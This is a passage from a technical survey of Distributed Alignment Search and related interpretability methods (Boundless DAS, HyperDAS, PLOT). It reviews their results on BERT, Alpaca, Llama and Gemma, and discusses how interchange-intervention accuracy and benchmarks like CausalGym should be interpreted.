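The training loop learns R, but the site and the dimension k are fixed before it starts. The simplest way to choose them is to train DAS many times and keep the best result. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), for instance, trains a separate subspace for every layer at every position in its sentence templates. Mueller and colleagues try every layer but only a few hand-selected token positions.

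Chang and colleagues ran a full sweep for the multiple-choice task in Gemma-2 2B. They considered only the last token, but fitted two variables at 26 layers with ten subspace dimensions from 16 to 1,152. These 520 fits took 509.6 minutes per run on an Nvidia A40 GPU, or about a minute each. They chose the layer and dimension on one set of pairs and measured the final score on another, which guards against the best of the 520 fits looking good by chance.

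The subspace size that such a sweep selects is a poor guide to how many dimensions the variable needs. The two equalities in hierarchical equality play identical roles, and each is a single truth value, but in one of Chang and colleagues' runs the sweep chose ten of 16 dimensions for the left equality and four for the right. For three carries in binary addition, which are also true or false, it chose two, eight and four. Many sizes can score almost equally well, so the choice depends on small differences in score on the selection pairs.

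### Boundless DAS: learning the dimension

*Interpretability at Scale* introduced Boundless DAS to avoid the sweep over k. Trying every k for a state with 1,024 dimensions would in principle take 1,024 runs per variable, and trying only a few values risks missing the right one. Boundless DAS needs one run because it learns both the rotation and where the variable's subspace ends.

It gives every rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 takes the coordinate from the source, a weight of 0 leaves the base's value in place, and a weight in between mixes them. If a variable's coordinates run from boundary a to boundary b, the weight of coordinate i is

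$$m_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i-a}{\beta}\right)\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{b-i}{\beta}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The temperature β controls how blurred the boundaries are. Training starts with β = 50, so if a = 0 and b = 400, coordinate 350 has a weight of 0.73 and coordinate 450 has a weight of 0.27. The weights change smoothly with b, so gradient descent can adjust b as well as R. During training, β falls to 0.1, which brings almost every weight close to 0 or 1. For the final test, the weights are exactly 0 or 1, so the swap is an ordinary distributed interchange intervention.

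In successful runs on Alpaca, each variable ended up with 5–10% of the state. In unsuccessful runs the subspace shrank to nothing, which suggests that the site had no causal role that the method could find. But a learned boundary does not always give a small subspace. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carry in addition in two versions of a model. The learned subspaces had 2,137 and 2,102 of the 4,096 dimensions, about half the state, even though the carry is either present or absent. The published training loss for Boundless DAS is only the cross-entropy, with no explicit penalty for using more dimensions than necessary.

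The method still needs a search over sites. *Interpretability at Scale* tested seven of Alpaca's 32 layers at each token position from the start of the queried amount to the end of the prompt. The rotation alone had 16.8 million parameters, and each fit took about 1.5 hours on one A100 GPU. The experiments took roughly two weeks in total on two eight-GPU machines. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* screened only four layers and two token positions. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) also uses Boundless DAS, and gives the manual search over k as the drawback of standard DAS.

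### HyperDAS: choosing the token positions

The last token of a multi-token name doesn't always hold the information about that name, though researchers often assume it does. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a hypernetwork (a network that produces the settings of another procedure) to choose the token positions for each pair of prompts.

The hypernetwork takes a description in words, such as "the country of a city", and can also read the language model's internal states on the base and source prompts. It scores every pairing of a base token with a source token, plus the option of leaving the base token alone. If the base is "Vienna is in" and the source is "I love Paris", it pairs "nna", the last piece of "Vienna", with "Paris". Swapping the country subspace between those tokens makes the language model answer "France".

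It adapts the subspace too. HyperDAS starts from one learned set of orthogonal directions and reflects them with the matrix

$$H = I - \frac{2uu^{\top}}{u^{\top}u}$$

where the hypernetwork computes the vector u from the description and the two prompts. A reflection keeps perpendicular directions perpendicular, so the result is always a valid subspace. This relaxes two assumptions of standard DAS, since both the position and the subspace can change with the input. The researcher still has to choose the layer, and Sun and colleagues also fixed the dimension at 128 after trying values from 32 to 2,048.

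The choice of tokens is all-or-nothing, so during training HyperDAS replaces it with a weighted mixture. At test time it keeps only the strongest one-to-one pairings. A training penalty discourages pairing one source token with many base tokens. Sun and colleagues found that the hypernetwork copied the name's last token into most of the base prompt when there was no penalty, and blended all the source states together when the penalty was too strong. Both versions scored about 94% with weighted mixtures, but under one-to-one pairings the version with no penalty did poorly and the one with too strong a penalty failed completely.

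The hypernetwork can also learn a shortcut. Suppose the base prompt is a question about Vienna's country, but the description specifies the latitude subspace. Swapping the latitude should leave the answer as "Austria". With access to the question, the hypernetwork can pass this test by making no swap, without finding where the model stores latitude. Sun and colleagues prevent this by hiding the question's attribute and every token after it from the hypernetwork.

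These safeguards do not guarantee that the model stores the variable at the chosen positions. For cities with three-token names, the main version of HyperDAS took information from the last token of the source's name in at least 95% of cases, but usually inserted it at the second-last token of the base's name. If HyperDAS had found the variable's location, we would expect the two positions to match. A version with a symmetry constraint used the last token for both, but scored lower on average. At layer 29 of the 32-layer model, HyperDAS often inserted information at punctuation marks in structured prompts, where no earlier work had found such attributes.

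For one epoch of training on the country attribute, HyperDAS needed about 2.4 times as much computation as MDAS, a version of DAS that trains on several requirements at once. But Sun and colleagues calculate that for all 23 attributes in the RAVEL benchmark, HyperDAS needs 68 GB of memory, while MDAS needs 110 GB because it uses a separate matrix for each attribute.

### PLOT: finding the site before training

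Chang and colleagues' method, PLOT, narrows down the sites before DAS learns a subspace. It relies on the idea that if a layer carries a variable, swapping that layer's state should change the network's output in the same way that swapping the variable changes the high-level model's output.

In the multiple-choice example from the previous section, the base's answer is C, and swapping the position of the correct option should change it to A. The effect on the high-level model is −1 for C, +1 for A and 0 for every other letter. Swapping the answer letter instead gives −1 for C and +1 for D. For each layer, PLOT swaps the whole state at the last token and records the change in each letter's logit. It averages these changes separately over questions that are reordered, relettered or both. This gives every variable and every layer a list of 78 numbers, which Chang and colleagues call its effect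 signature. With 200 training pairs and 26 layers, computing the layers' signatures takes 5,200 swaps and no gradient descent.

PLOT then compares the signatures using optimal transport, a mathematical method that here divides a fixed amount from each variable among the layers so that the overall mismatch between their signatures is as small as possible. Standard optimal transport also requires every layer to receive its share, even if it has nothing to do with the task. In all five runs, this requirement led PLOT to choose layer 6 for the position variable, where the swap never gave the right answer. After Chang and colleagues relaxed the requirement, PLOT chose layer 17 or 19, where whole-state swaps were right 68.5–77.5% of the time.

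To make the final choice, PLOT still tests real whole-state swaps at the six layers that received the most from each variable, and keeps the best layer. DAS then learns subspaces only at that layer, which reduces the number of fits for multiple choice from 520 to 20. The table gives the average IIA and running time over five runs.

| Task | DAS at every candidate site | DAS at the site PLOT selects |
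|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 99.1% in 54.7 seconds | 99.1% in 15.2 seconds |
| Multiple choice | 89.6% in 509.6 minutes | 87.5% in 25.3 minutes |

The loss in accuracy on multiple choice comes almost entirely from the position variable, where accuracy fell from 92.2% to 88.1%. PLOT can also skip DAS and select neurons directly. For hierarchical equality this took 3.9 seconds, compared with 184 seconds for the DAS sweep on the same laptop.

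Optimal transport may contribute less to these savings than choosing a layer first and searching within it. Chang and colleagues tested a simpler method that ranks the sites by the IIA of their swaps. Without DAS, this method scored 85.3% on multiple choice in 23.8 minutes, while optimal transport scored 83.3% in 49.1 minutes with the signatures described above and 86.2% in 40.9 minutes with a different kind of signature.

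Both approaches score a layer by swapping its entire state, which copies everything else in the state along with the variable. A layer could hold the variable in a clean subspace and still rank low because swapping the rest of the state disrupts the answer. A full DAS sweep would find that subspace but would take about twenty times as much compute.

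## What DAS has found in trained networks

In 2023, researchers applied DAS to two networks, each trained for a single task, and then to Alpaca, an early instruction-following language model. The experiments showed that DAS could find variables that a search over neurons missed. One of them also showed that a perfect IIA does not always establish what a subspace contains, a problem that recurred in later studies.

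### Hierarchical equality (2023)

Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network on 1.92 million examples of hierarchical equality. Each object was a random vector; in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), which reused the task, it was four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. The network gave the right answer every time, even for objects it had never seen, so it had not simply memorised which objects match.

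They then ran DAS on each layer of networks with 16 or 32 neurons per layer, using subspaces of one to 16 dimensions per variable. The table gives the best IIA for each hypothesis as a percentage, where guessing would give about 50%.

| Hypothesis | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 100 | 67 | 53 |
| Left equality only | 99 | 65 | 50 |
| Identity of the first object | 52 | 55 | 52 |

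The perfect score came from a layer of 16 neurons with eight dimensions for each equality, so the two subspaces filled the layer. One dimension per equality gave 88%, and two gave 97%. These scores are on the training pairs, but overfitting is unlikely to explain them because the rotation has only 120 adjustable numbers and there were 640,000 pairs.

We would expect the drop after layer 1 if the network first computes the two equalities and then compares them. Once the state holds only the result of the comparison, no subspace can represent one equality separately from the other.

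Geiger and colleagues also converted the learned rotation into the nearest alignment that uses whole neurons. They found the largest entry in the rotation matrix, assigned its neuron to its coordinate, removed that row and column, and repeated this until every neuron was assigned. This alignment scored 73% in layer 1, compared with 60% for brute-force search, so the search had missed better groups of neurons, though even these were far from perfect.

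DAS can also fail to find the best subspace. In the 16-neuron layer, it reached only 90% for the left equality alone. But the perfect alignment for both equalities must contain a subspace that swaps the left equality almost without error, since some of the pairs used to train that alignment swapped only the left equality. A DAS score is therefore a lower bound on how well the best subspace would do.

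### A second rotation inside the subspace

A subspace could pass the test for left equality by encoding the objects w and x rather than whether they are equal. Swapping it would replace both objects with those from the source input, which later layers would compare to get the source's value for left equality.

To check for this, Geiger and colleagues searched inside the subspace they had found. They froze the first rotation, kept only the k coordinates it had assigned to the variable, and trained a second rotation on those. The second rotation swaps half of the k coordinates, and its training labels come from a more detailed hypothesis, such as the identity of the first object. If W contains the k/2 rows of the second rotation that produce the swapped coordinates, the formula from the previous section becomes

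$$h^{*} = h_b + V^{\top}W^{\top}W V\,(h_s - h_b)$$

If part of the subspace holds the first object, this swap should replace that object and leave the second unchanged. The swap scored 50–51%, no better than guessing. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the network encodes an abstract relation of equality rather than the objects' identities.

The second test adds little here, because the search for the first object had already failed across the whole of layer 1, and the subspace is only a part of that layer. Ruling out identities also doesn't prove that the subspace holds a truth value. It could hold the difference between the two vectors, w − x, which is zero exactly when they are equal. Such a subspace would pass the test for equality and fail the test for identity, as this one did. (The hand-built network described by Geiger, Harding and Icard stores a distance of this kind.)

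### Lexical entailment in BERT (2023)

The second rotation gave a very different result in BERT. The task was Monotonicity NLI (MoNLI), which uses pairs of sentences that differ by one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The correct answer also depends on negation. Every sitar is an instrument, but "The people are not playing sitars" does not entail "The people are not playing instruments". The high-level model therefore has two true-or-false variables, one for whether the first word entails the second and one for whether the sentences contain a negation.

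*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) looked for the entailment variable in 36 whole vectors, taken from three token positions in each of BERT's 12 layers. With DAS, Geiger and colleagues could search inside a single vector, the state of the classification token. They tried layers 7, 9 and 11 of a BERT model they had fine-tuned to 100% accuracy on the task.

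The alignment with both variables scored 100% at layer 9, with 256 of the 768 dimensions for each variable. With the same subspace size, it scored 67% at layer 7 and 86% at layer 11. For entailment alone, 64 dimensions at layer 9 were enough for 100%. The nearest neuron-aligned solution scored about 50%. The paper lists brute-force scores for BERT, but all nine are identical to those for hierarchical equality, which looks like a copying error.

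Geiger and colleagues then trained a second rotation inside the entailment subspace to find the identity of one of the two words, and it scored 97–98%. They conclude that the apparent representation of entailment was a "data structure" holding two words.

A perfect IIA could not show whether the subspace holds the truth value of the entailment or the words themselves. Suppose the base pair is "taxi" and "car", and the source pair is "animal" and "dog", where the first word does not entail the second. If the subspace holds the truth value, the swap inserts "false". If it holds the words, the swap inserts "animal" and "dog", and a later layer computes "false" from them. Both hypotheses predict the same output for every pair, so distinguishing them requires swapping one word and leaving the other.

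The 97–98% result is weaker evidence for two words than it seems. The experiment tested only one word (the premise word according to the main text, the hypothesis word according to the appendix), and the conclusion about the other is inferred. Many pairs may also fail to distinguish a word from a truth value. If the base's first word is "taxi" and the source pair is "van" and "vehicle", copying the word "vehicle" gives "taxi" and "vehicle", which is an entailment, but so does copying the source's truth value. The two predictions differ only for words of intermediate generality, such as "car" in the source pair "vehicle" and "car". Geiger and colleagues do not report how often the predictions differ.

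### Price brackets in Alpaca (2023)

*Interpretability at Scale* was the first study to apply DAS to a language model with billions of parameters. Few open models of the time could solve problems that required an intermediate step, but Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model from Stanford, answered 85% of the price-bracket questions correctly.

The study compared four high-level models, all of which solve the task perfectly. The table gives each model's best IIA at any site and the approximate score with a random rotation, in per cent.

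| High-level model | Causal variables | Best IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the amount is above the lower bound | 90 | 50 |
| Left and right boundary | The same, and whether it is below the upper bound | 86 | 50 |
| Mid-point distance | The mid-point of the bracket | 70 | 60 |
| Bracket identity | Both bounds, as a single value | 72 | 60 |

The first two are compatible, since the second only adds a variable to the first. Both scored highest around layer 10, one or two tokens after the amount, and again at the last token in later layers, with lower scores in between. *Interpretability at Scale* infers that Alpaca makes the comparisons soon after reading the amount and later copies the results to the last token, where it produces the answer. At the layer-10 site, replacing the learned rotation with a random one lowered the score for both boundaries from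 83% to 53%.

The low scores of the other two hypotheses are harder to interpret because the search covered only the tokens from the amount onwards. The bracket comes earlier in the prompt, and attention heads can read it from there at any later layer. Alpaca could store the bracket or its mid-point at those earlier tokens, and the search would have missed it.

The study also tested whether the alignments still worked after the prompt changed:

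- **A new bracket.** A rotation trained only on the bracket from 5.49 to 8.49 dollars scored 94%. On the bracket from 2.51 to 5.51, which it had never seen, it scored 95%.
- **Irrelevant context.** Adding random sentences before the instruction, such as one about koalas taking naps, lowered the best score for both boundaries from 86% to 83%.
- **A new output format.** Asking for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No" also gave 83%. The scores fell mainly in the last few layers at the final token, where the state probably already encodes the particular word to be output.

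These results are good evidence against a subspace that merely raises the probability of the word "Yes", because such a subspace should fail when the answer is "True". (The study ran the same checks on an untrained network, which a later section covers.)

The alignment also worked on inputs that Alpaca got wrong. On 1,000 of these, the best IIA for both boundaries was 71%. The sites that scored well were largely the same as before, so Alpaca seems to use the same mechanism when it makes mistakes.

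### Months, weekdays and addition in Llama

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. The model does not move six steps around a circle, even though several models represent months and weekdays as points on one.

Llama answered every month question correctly if the sum was at most 12, but only 55% of those that went past December. Both kinds should be equally easy if the model computes the answer on a circle, so its mistakes already hinted that it doesn't, though they don't show what it computes instead.

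Feucht and colleagues used DAS to look for three variables: the starting month, the offset and the answer. If the base is "one month after July" and the source is "three months after January", swapping the starting month should give February, swapping the offset should give October, and swapping the answer should give April. They did the same for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums such as "6+8=". For each task, they used 3,584 training pairs and 512 test pairs, all from prompts that Llama answers correctly. They searched every layer at the last token, both before and after the MLP.

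In all four tasks, the important step was at layer 18. The table gives the test IIA at that layer, in per cent. Out of 4,096 dimensions, the subspaces had eight for months and weekdays and 14 to 16 for the other two tasks.

| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4 | 97.5 | 85.2 |
| Weekdays | 98.7 | 98.5 | 98.3 |
| Hours | 94.0 | 95.6 | 94.3 |
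| Addition | 61.7 | 63.8 | 96.6 |

After the MLP, the score for the starting month falls by about 80 points, which suggests this MLP combines the two inputs. The pattern is less clear for addition, where the inputs were already hard to separate before the MLP.

Whole-state patching could not have found all of this. The offset reaches the last token at about layer 15, and the starting value arrives later, when the state already holds the offset. Swapping the whole state would therefore replace both, while swapping only a subspace can change the starting value alone.

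Even so, the scores in the last column don't show whether the model has computed a month or a number. The label for the answer variable is the source's answer, which the swap would produce whether the subspace held "February" or 14. This is the same ambiguity as in BERT, and Feucht and colleagues resolved it by swapping between tasks. They joined the answer subspaces for months and addition, then copied the state from "six months after August" into an unrelated addition prompt. Llama should output 14 if the subspace holds a sum.

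Llama output the expected sum in more than 60% of cases, counting those where it added an extra 100 and gave 114, and it never output a month. The sums 3 and 15 both lead to March, but swapping them in produced different numbers. For month questions that Llama answers wrongly, such as twenty months after October, the swap produced the correct sum 63% of the time. In many of these cases, then, the model adds correctly but fails to convert the sum to a month. Copying in the other direction, from "6+8=" into a month question, gave the expected month about as often as Llama answers such questions correctly without intervention.

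Feucht and colleagues also used the answer subspace for addition to find individual neurons. In the layer-18 MLP, they found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, whose output lies largely within that subspace. Switching them off cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others left it at 86%. The 28 neurons respond periodically to the sum, with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 20, which suit decimal numbers but not months or weekdays. This evidence makes the DAS result more convincing because it does not depend on swapping a learned subspace.

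The evidence for weekdays is less consistent. Swapping weekdays into addition prompts gave sums 4 too high if Monday counts as 1, so Feucht and colleagues numbered Monday as 5. In another experiment, they counted Saturday as 0 because that gave the most consistent results. They acknowledge that they don't understand how Llama numbers the days. They also leave open how it turns 14 into February and whether other models work the same way.

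DAS has had mixed results elsewhere in arithmetic. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) uses it to study a model that solves sums presented as text or as images, and reports stable results across three training runs for a 32-dimensional numerical subspace at layer 37. But in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, swapping the carry in four-digit problems produced exactly the right altered answer in only 1.6% of test cases for one version of the model and 12.5% for the other. The learned subspaces covered about half of the state, so the low success rates are probably not due to too few dimensions. The carry may be at a site that wasn't searched, or these models may not use it as a separate variable at the sites that were.

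### Choosing a pronoun

The hypotheses so far were algorithms that give the right answer. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* also tests hypotheses about why models go wrong. In its prompts, a first sentence might refer to a technician as "they", a second to a customer as "she", and a third leaves a blank for the technician's pronoun. The study considers three mechanisms:

- **Group binding** stores the technician together with the stated pronoun, and gives "they".
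- **Recency** repeats the latest pronoun, and gives "she".
- **Stereotype** uses the pronoun that the model associates with the occupation, and gives "he".

Only the first is reliable. Adding the sentence about the customer lowered Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy from 83% to 51%. It is often impossible to tell from the answers alone which mechanism produced a mistake. For example, if the customer is "he", both recency and stereotype predict "he" for the technician.

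The study built three sets of 14,400 pairs. In each set, two of the mechanisms predict the same pronoun for the source, which is meant to isolate the third. The study then used Boundless DAS to train a rotation for each mechanism in six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. At the best layer, the IIA ranged from 60% to 100%. These scores came from mixed data in which the mechanisms often agree, so the study also froze the rotations and tested each one on all three sets.

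In all six models, the recency rotation scored highest of the three on the set designed to isolate recency and lowest on the set designed to isolate stereotype. In Gemma-2 9B, those scores were 99% and 0%. The rotations for group binding and stereotype, by contrast, tended to do well or badly on the same sets, and the study concludes that they share a subspace, which the models' answers could not have shown. This is plausible because both mechanisms link a pronoun to an occupation.

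However, the evidence that group binding is a separate mechanism is weak. On the set designed to isolate group binding, its rotation did not score highest in any of the six models. The study also reports inconsistent locations for the mechanisms. For OLMo-2 7B, group binding is at layer 14 in one table and layer 8 in another.

The study's headline finding is that the three mechanisms together explain 91–99.5% of model behaviour. This figure, which is not an IIA, measures how closely a simple weighted combination of the three predictions matches the models' pronoun probabilities after whole-state patching, with no learned subspace. The measure is lenient, since a version with only group binding still scores between 70% and 98%. In several models, removing group binding from the combination left the match unchanged or slightly improved it.

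## Scoring an alignment and comparing DAS with other methods

The experiments in the previous section gave scores from about 50% to 100%. A score near either end is fairly easy to interpret, but the meaning of an IIA of, say, 85% depends on what a useless subspace would have scored on the same pairs, which pairs failed, and how the researcher chose the pairs. The same questions matter when we compare DAS with other methods, because a benchmark's ranking depends on the score it uses.

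### What an IIA of 85% means

Strictly, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network only if the two agree after every swap, so a single failure rules it out. Approximate abstraction is a weaker notion that measures how far the two are from agreeing. Let D(b, s) be 0 if the network's output on base b after the swap from source s matches the counterfactual label, and 1 if it does not. We can summarise the error by its average or by its maximum:

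$$E_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{b,s}\,[D(b,s)], \qquad E_{\max} = \max_{b,s}\, D(b,s)$$

IIA is 1 − E<sub>avg</sub>, where E<sub>avg</sub> is the average error over input pairs. The average is easier to estimate from a sample than the maximum error, but very different patterns of failure can produce the same average. If each pair is scored as right or wrong, the maximum is 1 whether the alignment fails on 15% of pairs or on one pair in a million, so it does not separate good approximations from bad ones. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) reviews proposed measures based on the average and on the maximum.

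If the output is true or false, a subspace could score 85% because swaps work on 70% of the pairs and give random outputs on the rest. It could also score 85% by succeeding on easy invariance pairs and failing on some sensitivity pairs. Or the inputs could fall into two groups, with 82% in one and 18% in the other, where swaps always work within a group and work half the time between groups. Then the hypothesis is missing a distinction that the network makes, which the average doesn't show.

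A better baseline than random guessing is often the highest score we can get on the same pairs without learning anything, whether by making no swap, swapping a random subspace or patching the whole state. Arad and colleagues report that whole-state patching scores 77% at the best layer of Gemma-2 2B for the position of the correct option in multiple-choice questions. An IIA of 85% would cover only about a third of the distance from 77% to 100%. For the carry in two-digit addition, whole-state patching in Llama-3.1 8B scores 45%, so 85% would cover nearly three quarters of the distance to 100%.

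The ceiling on IIA may also be below 100%, even after the researcher discards the inputs the network gets wrong. The network may store two variables in a way that no subspace can separate, and gradient descent may miss the best subspace. An IIA of 85% therefore doesn't refute the hypothesis on its own, and we have to look at the failures to learn more.

### Dividing the inputs by whether the swap works

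In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) look for groups of inputs within which an imperfect alignment works almost perfectly. They take a few hundred inputs that the network answers correctly, swap every pair in both directions, and draw a graph in which a line joins two inputs if both swaps give the right output. They search this graph for large groups, or buckets, in which at least 98% of the possible lines are present. Finding the largest such group exactly is too slow, so they grow groups one input at a time from the ten best-connected inputs. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

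Their first example is a GPT-2 small model trained to evaluate "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are comparisons between input tokens, each true half the time. They deliberately started with a high-level model that contained only the final answer. DAS found a one-dimensional subspace at an early site with an IIA of about 78%. In the larger bucket of inputs, "A and B" was almost always false, and in the other it was true. When "A and B" is false, the answer equals C, which suggests that the early site holds C rather than the final answer.

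We can check this by calculating the expected IIA. If the site holds only C, the swap replaces the base's C with the source's. The result is wrong only if the source's C is false and "A and B" differs between the two inputs. C is false half the time and "A and B" is true a quarter of the time, so the result is wrong in 0.5 × 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, or about 19%, of pairs. The expected IIA is therefore 81%, close to the 78% that Li and colleagues measured.

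They therefore added "A and B" as a variable and repeated the procedure on an early, imperfect alignment for it, which separated out A. The resulting algorithm is "(A and B) or C" rather than "(A or C) and (B or C)", although the two give the same answer on every input. The researchers already had A, B and C as candidates for explaining the buckets, because bucketing does not show what the missing variable is.

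High scores inside a bucket should also be interpreted cautiously, because the search selected the bucket for its successful swaps. If "A and B" is true, the answer is always true, so any swap that leaves the answer unchanged succeeds within that bucket. Li and colleagues' second example is stronger evidence because the swaps change the answer. They gave Gemma-2 2B ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and asked who filled a particular container. They hypothesised that the model uses the relevant statement's position in the list to find the answer.

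With whole-state patching at layer 15, only 24% of pairs worked in both directions. The good bucket was mostly questions about the first three statements and the last one. A classifier that used only the statement's position selected a group with an IIA of 90%, in which 81% of pairs worked in both directions, as expected if the two directions fail independently (0.9 × 0.9). Another classifier, which used features from a sparse autoencoder (a network trained to reconstruct a state as a combination of a few features from a large learned set), selected a group with an IIA of 98%.

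So the hypothesis holds at the ends of the list and mostly fails in the middle. Earlier work had found the same pattern by plotting the score for each position, but bucketing doesn't require the researcher to know which property to plot. If the questions are spread evenly, the four good positions cover 40% of the inputs, and both inputs are at good positions in only 16% of pairs.

### How many swaps, and from which distribution

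A reported IIA is an estimate from a finite sample. If a researcher fixes the number of pairs n in advance, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the estimate is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ. For a test with 122 pairs, like the one Muratore and Mathis used for multiple choice, this is 12 points at 95% confidence, so a score of 85% is compatible with anything from 73% to 97%. An exact interval for pass-or-fail scores is narrower, about 78% to 91%. With 1,000 pairs, the Hoeffding margin falls to about four points.

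These intervals are no longer valid if the researcher keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) replaces them with confidence sequences, which stay valid however often the researcher checks. The more efficient version works like a series of bets. For each possible average $m$, the method starts with a capital of 1 and, after each score $Y_t$, multiplies it by $1 + \lambda_t(Y_t - m)$, where the stake $\lambda_t$ depends only on earlier scores. If $m$ is the true average, the bets are fair and the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The method therefore excludes every $m$ whose capital reaches 20.

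Asiaee tested this on a network that recognises handwritten digits. The high-level models were reduced versions of the network that kept 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. Each swap replaced the values of a random selection of the kept neurons with their values from another image, and the score was how often the original and reduced networks then gave the same answer. The table shows the score for different values of p, the probability of swapping each neuron, and how many tests each method needed to certify a score of at least 90% when p was 0.1.

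| How the neurons were reduced | Score, p = 0.1 | Score, p = 0.5 | Tests with betting | Tests with Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept those that vary most | 99.0% | 68.9% | 64 | 1,141 |
| Merged using fitted linear maps | 98.4% | 55.9% | 93 | 1,219 |
| Kept at random | 95.4% | 52.1% | 249 | 3,549 |

The same explanation scores 99% or 69% depending on how much each test swaps, and no confidence interval can show which figure is right. DAS swaps a fixed subspace, so it has no p, but its score similarly depends on the choice of source inputs, as it did with the reordered and relettered multiple-choice questions. A score should therefore come with a description of the input pairs used to compute it. Asiaee also warns that his method certifies the estimate of a score, not whether the explanation captures the network's causal structure.

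Narrow intervals also help when comparing methods. With p = 0.5, merging the neurons and keeping random ones differed by about three points. The margin for that difference was 6.7 points with the Hoeffding method and 1.6 with the betting method, so only the betting result supports a real difference. Picking the best of many candidates needs a further correction. A researcher who reports the best of 520 DAS fits and has no fresh pairs to test it on can divide the permitted error probability by 520.

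### Testing the metrics where the answer is known

Even an exactly measured IIA might not show whether an explanation is correct. To test this, Méloux and colleagues assembled ten systems whose correct high-level explanations are already known. They include a simulated gas, predators and prey, a logic circuit, the MOS 6502 processor, and a transformer that the Tracr compiler built from a written program. For each system, they made broken explanations by altering the model or the map between the two levels. They checked whether more than thirty metrics gave a low error to the correct explanation and a high error to the broken ones.

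Causal metrics did this most reliably, while metrics based on matching outputs or on the information in the internal states often failed to detect the difference. But in six small experiments designed to expose particular faults, IIA detected only two, while Méloux and colleagues' own metric, Causal Abstraction Error (CAE), detected all six.

Unlike IIA, CAE can compare intermediate variables as well as outputs, and it tests the components that an explanation treats as irrelevant. It overwrites these components with noise and checks that nothing changes. Without this noise test, CAE missed two of the six faults but still detected two that IIA missed, so the noise test accounts for only part of its advantage.

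CAE is harder to apply to DAS than to these systems. It needs a map from the network's numbers to the values of the high-level variables, and interchange interventions let the researcher avoid writing that map down. Also, when DAS aligns a single variable, the rest of the state is usually relevant because it carries the other variables. The result still shows that a high IIA leaves some kinds of faulty explanation undetected, and that measuring IIA more precisely would not reveal them.

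For most systems, CAE needed about 30 interventions to detect a wrong explanation, but rare errors take more. The Tracr transformer ranks the tokens in a sequence, and one wrong explanation of it failed only when the first token was the smallest. The number of tests needed to detect this error grew in proportion to the sequence length ℓ, as expected if the error appears in one of every ℓ sequences. By the same reasoning, if a DAS alignment fails on 1% of pairs, we need to test about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. With 122 pairs, we would see no failures about 30% of the time.

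### CausalGym and its control tasks

Benchmarks compare methods on the same network and the same input pairs. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) uses 29 linguistic tasks, mostly adapted from an earlier collection of grammar tests. In a typical pair, the base is "The author near the senators", which should continue with "is", and the source is "The authors near the senators", which should continue with "are". Each method supplies one direction in the residual stream, and the experiment replaces the base's component along that direction with the source's, using the rank-one formula from the section on how DAS learns its subspace.

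Apart from a random direction, the comparison includes these methods:

- **DAS** learns the direction whose swap best produces the source's answer.
- **A linear probe** learns the direction that best predicts whether the subject is singular or plural, for example.
- **Difference of means** subtracts the average state for one class from the average for the other. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) also corrects this for how the states vary within each class.
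- **Principal component analysis (PCA)** takes the direction along which the states vary most, without using the classes.
- **k-means** splits the states into two clusters without using the classes, then takes the difference between their averages.

The score is not IIA but the log odds-ratio

$$\log\left(\frac{p(y_b)}{p(y_s)}\cdot\frac{p^{*}(y_s)}{p^{*}(y_b)}\right)$$

where $y_b$ and $y_s$ are the base's and source's answers, and $p$ and $p^{*}$ are the model's probabilities before and after the swap. This measures how far the swap moves the logit difference towards the source's answer. It has no upper limit, so a direction that pushes the output too far beats one that moves it by the right amount. For each layer, Arora and colleagues took the best token position, then averaged over layers. They used 400 training and 100 test pairs per task on nine Pythia models, from 14 million to 6.9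 billion parameters.

DAS had the largest effect at every model size. In the largest model, DAS scored 9.95 and the probe scored 3.42. On a typical pair, DAS multiplied the odds of the source's answer by about 21,000, compared with about 31 for the probe.

But DAS is the only one of these methods that trains on the model's output. It is trained to make the source's answer likely after the swap, which is also what the benchmark measures. Testing on new sentences shows that it hasn't memorised the training pairs, but the direction it found may still change the answer without being the one the model uses.

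Arora and colleagues therefore added control tasks, an idea from research on probes. They kept the same sentences and classes but replaced the two answers with the arbitrary words "dog" and "give". Neither word is related to whether the subject is singular or plural, so a method that reveals how the model works should have little effect here. The method's selectivity is its effect on the real task minus its effect on the control task.

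| Method | Effect, 70M model | Selectivity, 70M model | Effect, 6.9B model | Selectivity, 6.9B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 7.60 | 2.87 | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 2.70 | 2.86 | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference of means | 2.12 | 2.15 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| k-means | 1.20 | 1.09 | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| PCA | 1.16 | 1.05 | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| LDA | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
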